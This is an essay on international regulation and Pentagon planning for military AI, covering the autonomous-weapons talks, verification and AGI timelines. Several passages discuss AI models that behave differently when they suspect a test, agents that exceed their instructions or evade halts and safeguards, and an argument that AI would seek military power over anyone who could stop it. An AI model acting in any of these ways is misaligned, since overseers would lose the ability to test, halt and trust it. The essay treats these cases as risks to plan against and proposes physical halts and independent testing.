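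The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target humans "directly". A drone that attacks tanks would remain legal, even though it kills the crews. The best argument for this distinction is that software can recognise a tank by its shape but can't easily tell a surrendering soldier from one who is still fighting. The ban would make defence harder for an army as short of soldiers as Ukraine's, because it could not leave a gun to defend a trench against infantry after jamming had cut the gun's link to its operator.

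A ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, since all software that learns from data makes some errors. States would have to agree on how much testing to require and under what conditions. Weapons that keep learning after deployment would be the easiest to rule out, because a test is weak evidence of how they will behave even a few days later.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a school or a petrol station becomes a lawful target only if an armed force uses it. Software can rarely judge from a picture whether that is the case. This rule would forbid attacks like the Russian drone strike at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

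Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate make it less likely to meet something its commander did not foresee. Suppose a group of drones mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target once, on average, for every 10,000 square kilometres it searches for an hour. If the group searched an area 10 kilometres by 10 kilometres for two hours, it would make about one mistake in 50 missions. If it searched an area 100 kilometres by 100 kilometres for a day, and had enough drones to attack everything it found, it would make about 24 mistakes in one mission.

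A limit on AI in nuclear command has wide support in principle, since most nuclear-armed states say that people will keep the decision to launch. But the software that supports that decision may not be separate from other military software. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces includes nuclear command. A warning could therefore pass through AI built for conventional war, and a promise about the launch decision alone would not cover that use.

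### Software that only recommends targets

Most draft treaties cover only autonomous weapons, so software that proposes targets to an officer is outside their scope, even if the officer barely checks them. Such a treaty would not have applied to Israel's Lavender system, whose recommendations officers approved, or to the US strike on the school in Minab. It would leave out the software behind the best-documented concerns about AI and civilian deaths.

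Until September, the UN draft required people to review AI-identified targets before a strike, but the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove this requirement, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation.

Almost every headquarters uses software to sort information, so a rule covering all decision support would apply even to maps and spreadsheets. States could instead cover only programs that name or rank particular people or places to attack, and require a reviewer to see the underlying evidence and its date. This rule would still be difficult to enforce, but it would be clear which programs it covered.

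### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

The members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed. At the 2021 review conference, members agreed to keep talking but not to start negotiating a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2023 they told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding what kind of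 agreement it would be.

Support for negotiations then grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). The peace organisation WILPF (2026) reports that the number rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined.

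The text became weaker as its support grew. On the last day of the experts' talks in September, US and Russian diplomats rewrote much of it in a closed meeting, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency on the Washington Post's findings. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The US and Russian diplomats removed requirements that humans review targets and that weapons work predictably and reliably. Several similar requirements are already US policy under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. US diplomats possibly resisted them because the Pentagon was rewriting that policy and didn't want a UN text to restrict the new version.

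### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Fifty states, including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted the November review conference to schedule 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, which Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes to Russia. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into the early hours of Saturday. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal changed.

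| When | What the proposal asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
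| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol would have been a binding addition to the convention, while an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. Without the words "prohibitions and restrictions", the instrument does not have to forbid anything. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and much of this happened in private, but other accounts agree on the result.

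According to JURIST, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). It is progress that the experts must now draft an instrument rather than elements of one, but "significant" seems generous because a single objection in 2028 could still prevent a protocol.

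### The reasons on each side

The United States prefers voluntary norms, with each state imposing its own controls in line with existing law. Russia argues that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited by JURIST, Russia also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The majority replies that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. In a United Nations working paper (2025), supporters of the experts' draft called it "coherent and well-structured" and a sufficient basis for completing the group's task.

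Russia and its opponents correctly agree that existing law applies, but the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not specify how long a drone may search a town or whether it may choose people as targets. Each government can answer those questions for itself, and the answers may differ most when a war is going badly.

Governments can revise the kind of voluntary text the United States prefers as soon as the technology changes, while amending a treaty can take years. A treaty also does little against an enemy that ignores it. But a state that breaks a voluntary norm has broken no law, so other governments have weaker grounds for complaint. Interests also influence the positions of both sides. The United States and Russia are major arms producers, while many supporters of a ban have no such weapons to give up, though France and Germany both have large arms industries.

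Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen opposed. According to JURIST, the campaign also counted 98 states that backed negotiations or were open to them at the November conference. In August, it put the number ready to negotiate from the experts' draft at more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Under a consensus rule, however, even a few opponents can block a treaty, and a government that favours a treaty in general may still reject a particular definition.

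A narrow enough definition would make almost any ban ineffective. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning weapons that combined several features, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. A state could avoid such a ban by adding an off switch, even if nobody would have time to use it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, Austria warned in 2025 that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion for decades. The United States answered that states needed both quality and consensus and could achieve them.

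### Routes outside the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did with landmines. In 1996 the convention's members could agree only on modest limits on mines. Canada then invited willing states to draft a full ban, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. About 160 states now belong to it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026.

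The landmine ban still led many armies to destroy their stocks, and it made mines harder to buy and harder to defend in public. A treaty on autonomous weapons could stop its members from buying or exporting them. But inspectors can count mines and blow them up, whereas a software update can give a drone the ability to choose targets or take it away. The recent withdrawals from the landmine ban also suggest that states which feel threatened will leave a treaty that restricts a weapon they want.

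The Arms Trade Treaty may be a better model. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the finished text at a UN conference. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and the assembly adopted it by vote within days. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could use the expert group to write the best text they can by 2028, then take it to the General Assembly if one or two states block it. But by then they may have weakened the text to try to win those states over, as they did in November.

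The General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023, 164 states supported the first one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, urged the experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". These resolutions express political support but are not legally binding.

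Voluntary declarations cover more kinds of AI. In February 2023 the United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it has no inspectors or penalties. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left that out.

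The United States announced the declaration at the first REAIM summit, a meeting on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea held in The Hague. About 60 states, including China, endorsed that summit's call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed that summit's declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

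| Route | Support | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 members | No rules specific to autonomous weapons yet; draft due by 2028 |
| Separate treaty | No text; 130 states favour a binding instrument in some form | Would bind only states that join |
| General Assembly resolutions | 156 states in 2025 | Not binding |
| Political Declaration | 58 states by November 2024 | Not binding |
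| REAIM declaration | 35 states in 2026 | Not binding |

The voluntary texts cover software that most treaty drafts leave out, so a planner can still use them as a checklist. However, support for them has been falling at the REAIM summits, which is discouraging. Since these commitments are voluntary, the fall suggests that governments are put off by more than the prospect of being legally bound.

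### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Arms control has usually depended on things that inspectors can see or measure. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. Nobody has a comparable instrument for predicting what a neural network will do.

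Suppose a treaty required a person to approve each attack. Inspectors visit a base and see that every drone needs its operator's approval to attack. That night, an engineer changes one setting on all the drones so that they can attack without approval. Even if the inspectors return the next day, the engineer may be able to change the setting back before they reach the hangar.

States also have good military reasons to hide how well their software works. To prove that its drones do not attack ambulances, an army might have to show how they recognise one, and an enemy could then disguise its lorries to match. A demonstration is also weak proof, because the army could load different software in wartime.

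Fujimoto and Benz compare limiting military AI to limiting biological weapons. States banned biological weapons in 1972 but have never agreed on formal verification, partly because the same research is used in medicine, many countries can do it, and private companies are involved. All three are true of military AI, and software also changes faster than laboratories do.

### Proposed technical answers

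Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control because diplomats can't solve these problems alone. They want governments to agree on which parts of a system each side will show the other, such as its code, training data and logs. They also propose studying whether states could monitor the computing power used for military AI. They hypothesize that in military uses, more computing power goes with more risk.

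A limit on computing power may work for large models that plan campaigns, but it looks doubtful for drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a cheap commercial computer, and programs that recognise vehicles can be small. A limit high enough to allow ordinary business use would probably miss most self-targeting weapons.

Software fingerprints are more promising for drones. A standard calculation turns a program into a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could record the code of an approved version and later compare it with what is on each drone, without learning how the software recognises targets. If 5 percent of a fleet carried altered software, checking 60 drones at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This works only if the drones have tamper-resistant hardware that reports the code accurately, and if inspectors arrive before anyone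 can restore the approved version. A matching code shows only that the software is unchanged, so someone still has to test what the approved version does.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the necessary methods are immature and that the time for AI arms control may not have come. They also take seriously the objection that openness could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Their case for more research is convincing, but research is unlikely to remove the main obstacle, which is governments' unwillingness to negotiate. In Geneva, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" before states had reached the question of inspections. Better tools would help most once governments want an agreement and need a way to trust it.

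### What states can check now

States can check compliance with some limits without reading a weapon's software. If two navies agree to keep armed uncrewed boats 20 kilometres from a disputed island, radar and satellites can show whether they comply. Limits on a drone's range and flight time can also be partly checked by looking at the drone, because both depend on its size, fuel and engine. Inspectors could check whether a weapon has the receiver it needs to be recalled by radio, but they could not tell whether its software would obey the signal.

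Investigators can learn more after an attack, as they did from the unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone. This is the clearest example so far of outsiders checking an autonomous weapon's target selection, but it was possible only because the computer was unencrypted, which Russian engineers can easily change. A more dependable approach would be to require each weapon to send its operators a sealed record of its orders, software version and chosen target before it strikes. After a disputed attack, the state that used the weapon could show that record to an agreed panel. A guilty government might refuse or claim that the record was lost, but repeated refusals would at least give others evidence to act on.

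States can also exchange information that does not reveal how a weapon finds its targets. They could publish their rules on human approval, describe how they conduct legal reviews, and notify each other before exercises with large swarms. These measures can't prove that a drone requires human approval, but they make a sudden change in policy easier to notice. Russia and the United States could take part without accepting a treaty. The experts could write the forms for these exchanges in 2027, while states continue to argue over a binding protocol.

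## Why planning should start before superhuman AI, and what will still apply then

UN experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the software may be far more capable by the time they finish. A government could wait, prepare only for superhuman AI, or plan now around the limited systems that armed forces already use. The case for planning now rests on five claims: narrow AI already has large military effects; armed forces change slowly; early choices of software, contracts and doctrine are hard to undo; rivalry makes restraint harder over time; and practice with limited systems prepares people for stronger ones. Some of these claims are only partly true, and the parts that are true affect what a planner should do first.

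### Large effects from limited software

The software that steers a drone over its last few hundred metres can do little else. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that average Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones might hit their targets 15 to 20 percent of the time, and elite pilots up to 75 percent. With the new guidance systems, he said, the rate is above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training.

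These figures come from conversations with pilots and developers, not a controlled trial. But even half the gain would matter a lot to a small European army with no reserves, because it could train replacements in an afternoon. The claim that narrow AI has large effects is the strongest of the five.

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, goes much further, arguing that narrow AI could give one state an advantage decisive enough to dominate every rival. He thinks a nuclear power's intelligence service is the most likely to achieve this, by combining several narrow AI programs. For example, one might locate an enemy's nuclear weapons while others break its codes and plan a disarming strike. He expects such a lead to last at most a year.

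The war on Iran is evidence that better AI does not make dominance easy. The United States had far better AI and still could not make the Strait of Hormuz safe for tankers. Disarming a nuclear power would be harder, because a single undetected missile submarine could destroy several cities. Turchin points out that a government might not know it had a decisive advantage, since rivals conceal what they can do. A government could also wrongly believe it had such an advantage, which seems more likely and more dangerous.

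### Where armed forces are slow

The Pentagon can adopt software quickly, as the spread of its chatbot service showed, but its rules and habits change much more slowly. By April 2026 it had not finished its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and earlier that year most posts in the office in charge of the plan were empty.

The Pentagon also fails to expand AI trials that produce impressive results, according to Horowitz in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*. Similarly, Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security*, that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

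Armed forces are slow to change doctrine, oversight and training, but they buy software much faster. This is worse than being slow at everything. If soldiers get a tool in six months and the rules for using it take three years, they will have no rules for two and a half years. Planners can shorten that period only by starting on the rules before the tool arrives.

### Which choices are hard to undo

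The replacement of Claude shows that an army can undo its choice of language model within months. Ships take far longer to replace. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that the ten years to 2040 bring a century of progress. By then, before the last of the twelve new US Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment, the science of detection would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers expected at the end of its life.

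This is an illustration, not a forecast, and OpenAI benefits if people believe that AI will transform everything. But the basic problem would remain even if the effect were much smaller. If research only doubled in speed, a submarine with a 40-year life would have to stay hidden despite 80 years' worth of progress in detection at today's pace.

Contracts, data and doctrine take longer to change than software but less time than ships. An army that signs away the right to test a model can ask for it back when the contract is renewed, but by then its staff may depend on the product. The ten years between the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 suggest that doctrine is also slow to change. Planners should therefore spend most of their early effort on long-lived equipment, contract terms, record-keeping and training, and can leave the choice of model until last.

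### Whether restraint gets harder

A speech by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, shows how rivalry reduces caution. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that obstacles such as testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks". He also set up a team that can waive any requirement that is not in law. An officer who wants three more months of trials must now argue against the department's stated policy.

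Restraint does not always get harder with time. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the year before. Trump and Xi reached their understanding about human involvement in major operations after years of rivalry over AI. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that restraint gets harder as long as nothing goes badly wrong. But a government that waits for a crisis before agreeing to limits risks not surviving it.

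Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that an AI with unlimited goals, even kind ones, would seek military means because it would need power over anyone who might stop it. States, meanwhile, want military AI to use against each other. An AI project that cooperates with a defence ministry would have an early advantage and could improve faster than civilian projects. But the AI's values would be distorted, because winning would tend to become the goal instead of a means. Two such systems might then fight each other, with people caught between them.

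Much of this depends on the assumption that advanced AI will pursue goals without limit, which today's targeting software does not do. History has also gone differently so far, since private companies lead the research and the Pentagon buys from them. But the Pentagon's demand that suppliers allow any lawful use of their AI shows the pressure that the two describe.

Preparation can add to that pressure. In June 2026 a member of the House of Representatives proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the Pentagon (Harrigan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The proposal includes sensible work such as wargames and emergency plans, but it also asks the Pentagon to assess whether to run its own secure project to build AGI. An office that both wrote the safeguards and hoped to build AGI would have a reason to keep the safeguards weak, so a government should give those jobs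 to different people.

### What practice can teach

Staff who record every recommendation, rehearse a halt and work a day without the software are practising skills they will still need with a better model. The defence act for 2026 supports such practice. Basumallik and colleagues describe its provision for AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which staff can experiment without affecting real operations.

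Practice can also teach the wrong lessons. It can make reviewers trust reliable software too much, and a crew that has switched off the same program every week for years without trouble has learned little about a program that might evade the switch. Exercises should therefore include failures that nobody has yet seen in service. For instance, a person could secretly play an AI model that hides its mistakes. If exercises include such failures, it is reasonable to claim that practice prepares people for stronger AI, though nobody can test the claim until that AI exists.

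### How fast the software improves

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can finish half the time, based on how long each task takes skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The longest result for a public model was 27 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had put the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

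The table compares both rates with some official dates, counting from 1 December 2026.

| Date | Event | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Pentagon committee reports on advanced AI | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| October 2027 | US Autonomous Warfare Command begins basic work | 7 times | 2.7 times |
| January 2028 | First assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems are due | 12 times | 3.6 times |
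| December 2028 | UN experts' drafting period ends | 100 times | 11 times |

By the end of 2028, at the faster rate, a model could finish some software tasks that would take one person 2,700 hours, which is more than a year's work. At the slower rate, the figure would be about 290 hours. At either rate, AI would be much more capable when the UN experts finish their text than when they started. The pace could change, so neither column is a prediction.

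### Why combat will not follow the same curve

These numbers are weak evidence of how quickly AI will get better at fighting. A computer can check thousands of times a day whether a program passes its tests, and developers use these checks to train models by trial and error. But a commander may not learn for months whether a strike hit the right building or helped the campaign.

METR's results show that AI progress is uneven. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether an enemy is bluffing is more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

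METR's tasks also have no enemy who tries to make the model fail. Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for most military uses. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate and finished half of all 27-hour tasks, it would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Even a perfect plan would need aircraft, fuel and ammunition, and the supply of these doesn't double every few months.

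Cyber operations are the main exception, because the work is done in software and the result is often easy to check. Planning is a partial exception, since a computer can check whether a convoy has enough fuel but not whether a town is worth taking. Cyber tools will probably change within months, planning tools within a year or so, and the conduct of ground combat more slowly.

### When stronger AI might arrive

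Some forecasts leave almost no time to plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, less than a year away. He bases this on a study in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

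*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from earlier in 2026, gave a median forecast of three years to AGI. It predicted that progress on METR's measure would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure for growth was still about tenfold a year. Horowitz told Schneider that people could still be arguing in 15 years about whether AGI had arrived. Several years earlier, Turchin and Denkenberger cited work that put self-improving superintelligence a few decades to centuries away. Pruet and colleagues declined to give dates, and none of the security experts they interviewed felt able to predict the outcome.

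These forecasts don't all concern the same event. AI could take over AI research well before it matched people at everything else, and an army would need more time to put it to use. Even short-range forecasts are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher found that predictions made in January 2026 looked too cautious within weeks, and guessed that models would manage software tasks more than 100 hours long by the end of the year. METR's November result was 27 hours, though on harder tasks, so the new guess may have been too high.

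A range from less than a year to several decades is too wide for a plan that depends on a date. Planners need measures that would be worth having at either end.

### Objections to starting now

Early rules may fit the wrong technology. The Pentagon's directive concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves, but software that recommends targets has since become at least as important. Pruet and colleagues add that the line between specialised and general models is blurring, so a rule for "image recognition" could soon miss much of what a system does.

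Rules about results should last longer than rules about technology. The rule "Someone must check the date of the evidence before we bomb a building" applies whether a person, an image model or a superhuman planner proposed the target. Navies have let guns fire automatically under supervision for more than forty years, through several generations of electronics. A rule that has to name a technology should expire after a year or two unless someone renews it.

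Horowitz told Schneider that AGI may not bring a single jump in ability, and that a technical breakthrough is not the same as adoption by a government. This is a good objection to a plan that begins on the day AGI arrives, because there may be no such day. But it supports planning now, because if ability rises gradually, forces will use somewhat stronger systems under old rules each year that planning is delayed.

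His doubt also bears on the fear that a country might attack a rival to stop it from reaching AGI first. Horowitz says such an attack makes sense only if AGI is a finish line, second place is worthless, and the attacker knows what to hit and when, and he doubts all three. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were to succeed at random times over a year, the first would be only about eight hours ahead of the second, though they add that most such teams work on narrow AI. With ten teams, the average gap would be 33 days. A lead that short may not justify a war with a nuclear power, unless the leader could use it to stop everyone else.

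Work on narrow systems can still be useful even if superhuman AI comes soon. If it arrives in a year and a rule for rechecking old targets takes six months to adopt, the rule would be in force for six months before then, much longer than the 38-day Iran campaign. If 1 percent of that campaign's 13,000 targets were wrong and the rule had caught half of them, it would have spared about 65 places.

The objection is stronger against slow projects. An army that expected superhuman AI in 2028 would be foolish to work until 2029 on a certificate for today's image models, but it could still write a rule on old targets this winter.

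### What carries over to stronger AI

Two developments in 2026 make it harder to assume that today's safeguards will work on stronger models. Testers found that some advanced models often suspect they are being tested, and AI companies disclosed cases in which agents went beyond their instructions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though neither development shows that a model is plotting against its users.

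As calculated earlier, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 percent, provided the system behaves in trials as it would in the field. If a model recognises nine trials in ten and is more careful in those, only 30 trials are informative, and testers would not know which ones. The true failure rate could then be as high as 10 percent. Testers would need trials that look like ordinary work, and they would need to monitor the model after it enters service.

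| Part of the plan | What should still apply | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority | A named person sets the aim and answers for the attack | Relying on that person to spot the model's mistakes |
| Testing | Independent testers, secret test material, checks after every update | Treating each clean trial as equally good evidence |
| Halts | Limits on power, network access and ammunition that the model can't change | A stop command that the model has to obey |
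| Communication with rivals | Hotlines, test calls, notice of large exercises | The assumption that officers know what their own system is doing |

Human authority needs the most rethinking. If a model plans better than any officer, an officer who overrules it will usually make the plan worse by the model's measure of success. The officer would still have reason to decide what counts as success, so writing down the aim before opening the planning tool would matter even more.

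A halt is more likely to survive if it is physical. A boat that carries four missiles can't fire a fifth, whatever its software does. If the limit were only in software, the program could override it or an intruder could change it.

Communication may become easier to justify, because losing control of an AI system would threaten both sides. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said in November that China's leaders don't want rogue AI agents hacking their water authorities "any more than we do" (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

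Some numbers in today's plans, such as minimum review times, the number of reviewers on a shift and the price of stopping a drone, depend on current equipment and will become outdated. Planners should record how they worked out each figure so that their successors can change the inputs without starting again.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to do some of this planning through a steering committee, under a section of the 2026 defence act reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). A 2025 bill in Congress had called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

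The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It must also forecast the technologies that could lead to such AI, assess what adversaries may do with AI, and study how advanced AI would affect commanders. Finally, it must develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, including ways for people to override it, and prepare defences against an enemy that has it.

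| Requirement | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the committee | 1 April 2026 | No public confirmation by 30 June |
| Meet at least every three months | Continuing | No public record of a meeting by 30 June |
| Report to Congress, with a public version | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| End of the committee | 31 December 2027 | Not yet due |

It is still unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik and colleagues, who looked for evidence up to 30 June, point out that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce the committee, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that it missed the deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth to have staff briefed on the plans within 60 days.

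Even if the committee started on time, it may meet only three or four times before its report is due. At METR's faster rate, the length of software tasks that AI can finish grows by almost 80 percent between quarterly meetings. The law gives the committee no staff or money of its own, and its members are so busy that they may send deputies. All its members come from the Pentagon, although the State Department would handle most talks with China.

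The first duty also leaves a gap, because a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system does not cover systems already in use. The committee could fill the gap by studying how reviewers, halts and records have worked in Iran, and asking which of them would fail with a stronger model. It will have eleven months after the report to put its findings into practice, and Basumallik and colleagues think this work could matter more than the report.

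### Events that should change the plan

People planning for an uncertain technology should specify what would make them revise their plan. Otherwise they may explain away each new event as a small change. Harrigan's amendment would help by having the Pentagon define tiers of AGI based on what systems can do, such as deceive people or carry out military research.

The name that a government or company gives its AI is a poor trigger for planning, because the name can change when the AI itself hasn't, as has happened in the US. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that US agencies have replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more hopeful than accurate. The White House also attached the new term to an executive order in September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils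 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Better triggers are observable events that point to a particular part of the plan. The thresholds below are starting points for argument.

| Event | What to revise |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more than half of the wrong targets that testers plant | Human approval, starting with what reviewers see and how long they have |
| A model behaves worse in disguised tests than in obvious ones | Every approval that relied on the obvious tests |
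| An agent in military use leaves its permitted network or ignores a halt, even once | All uses of that agent, which should stop until investigators find the cause |
| Software beats experienced planners on unfamiliar problems, with graders who don't know which plan is whose | Who drafts plans, and how commanders set aims |
| An AI agent breaks into a realistic copy of a defended power grid without help | Cyber defences and the manual operation of essential services |
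| An enemy uses self-targeting weapons in more than a tenth of its attacks for a month | Jamming, air defence and the protection of civilians |
| A new sensor repeatedly finds submarines that older ones miss | Nuclear forces and warning procedures |
| A rival fails to answer two test calls in a row | Rules for automated forces near that rival |

Some of these events would happen inside companies, which may not want to publish them. Two proposals in Congress would give planners earlier warning than company blog posts. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the Senate bill would require AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million to disclose cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would also have to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and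 serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* proposes a Pentagon programme to track and fix AI incidents.

Planners will still miss some events and an enemy will hide others, so planners should also review the whole plan every six months, even if nothing seems to have happened. At METR's faster rate, the length of the software tasks that AI can finish roughly triples in that time. Someone outside the planning staff should keep the list of triggers and have the authority to call a review, because the people who wrote a plan are usually slower than others to notice that it is out of date.
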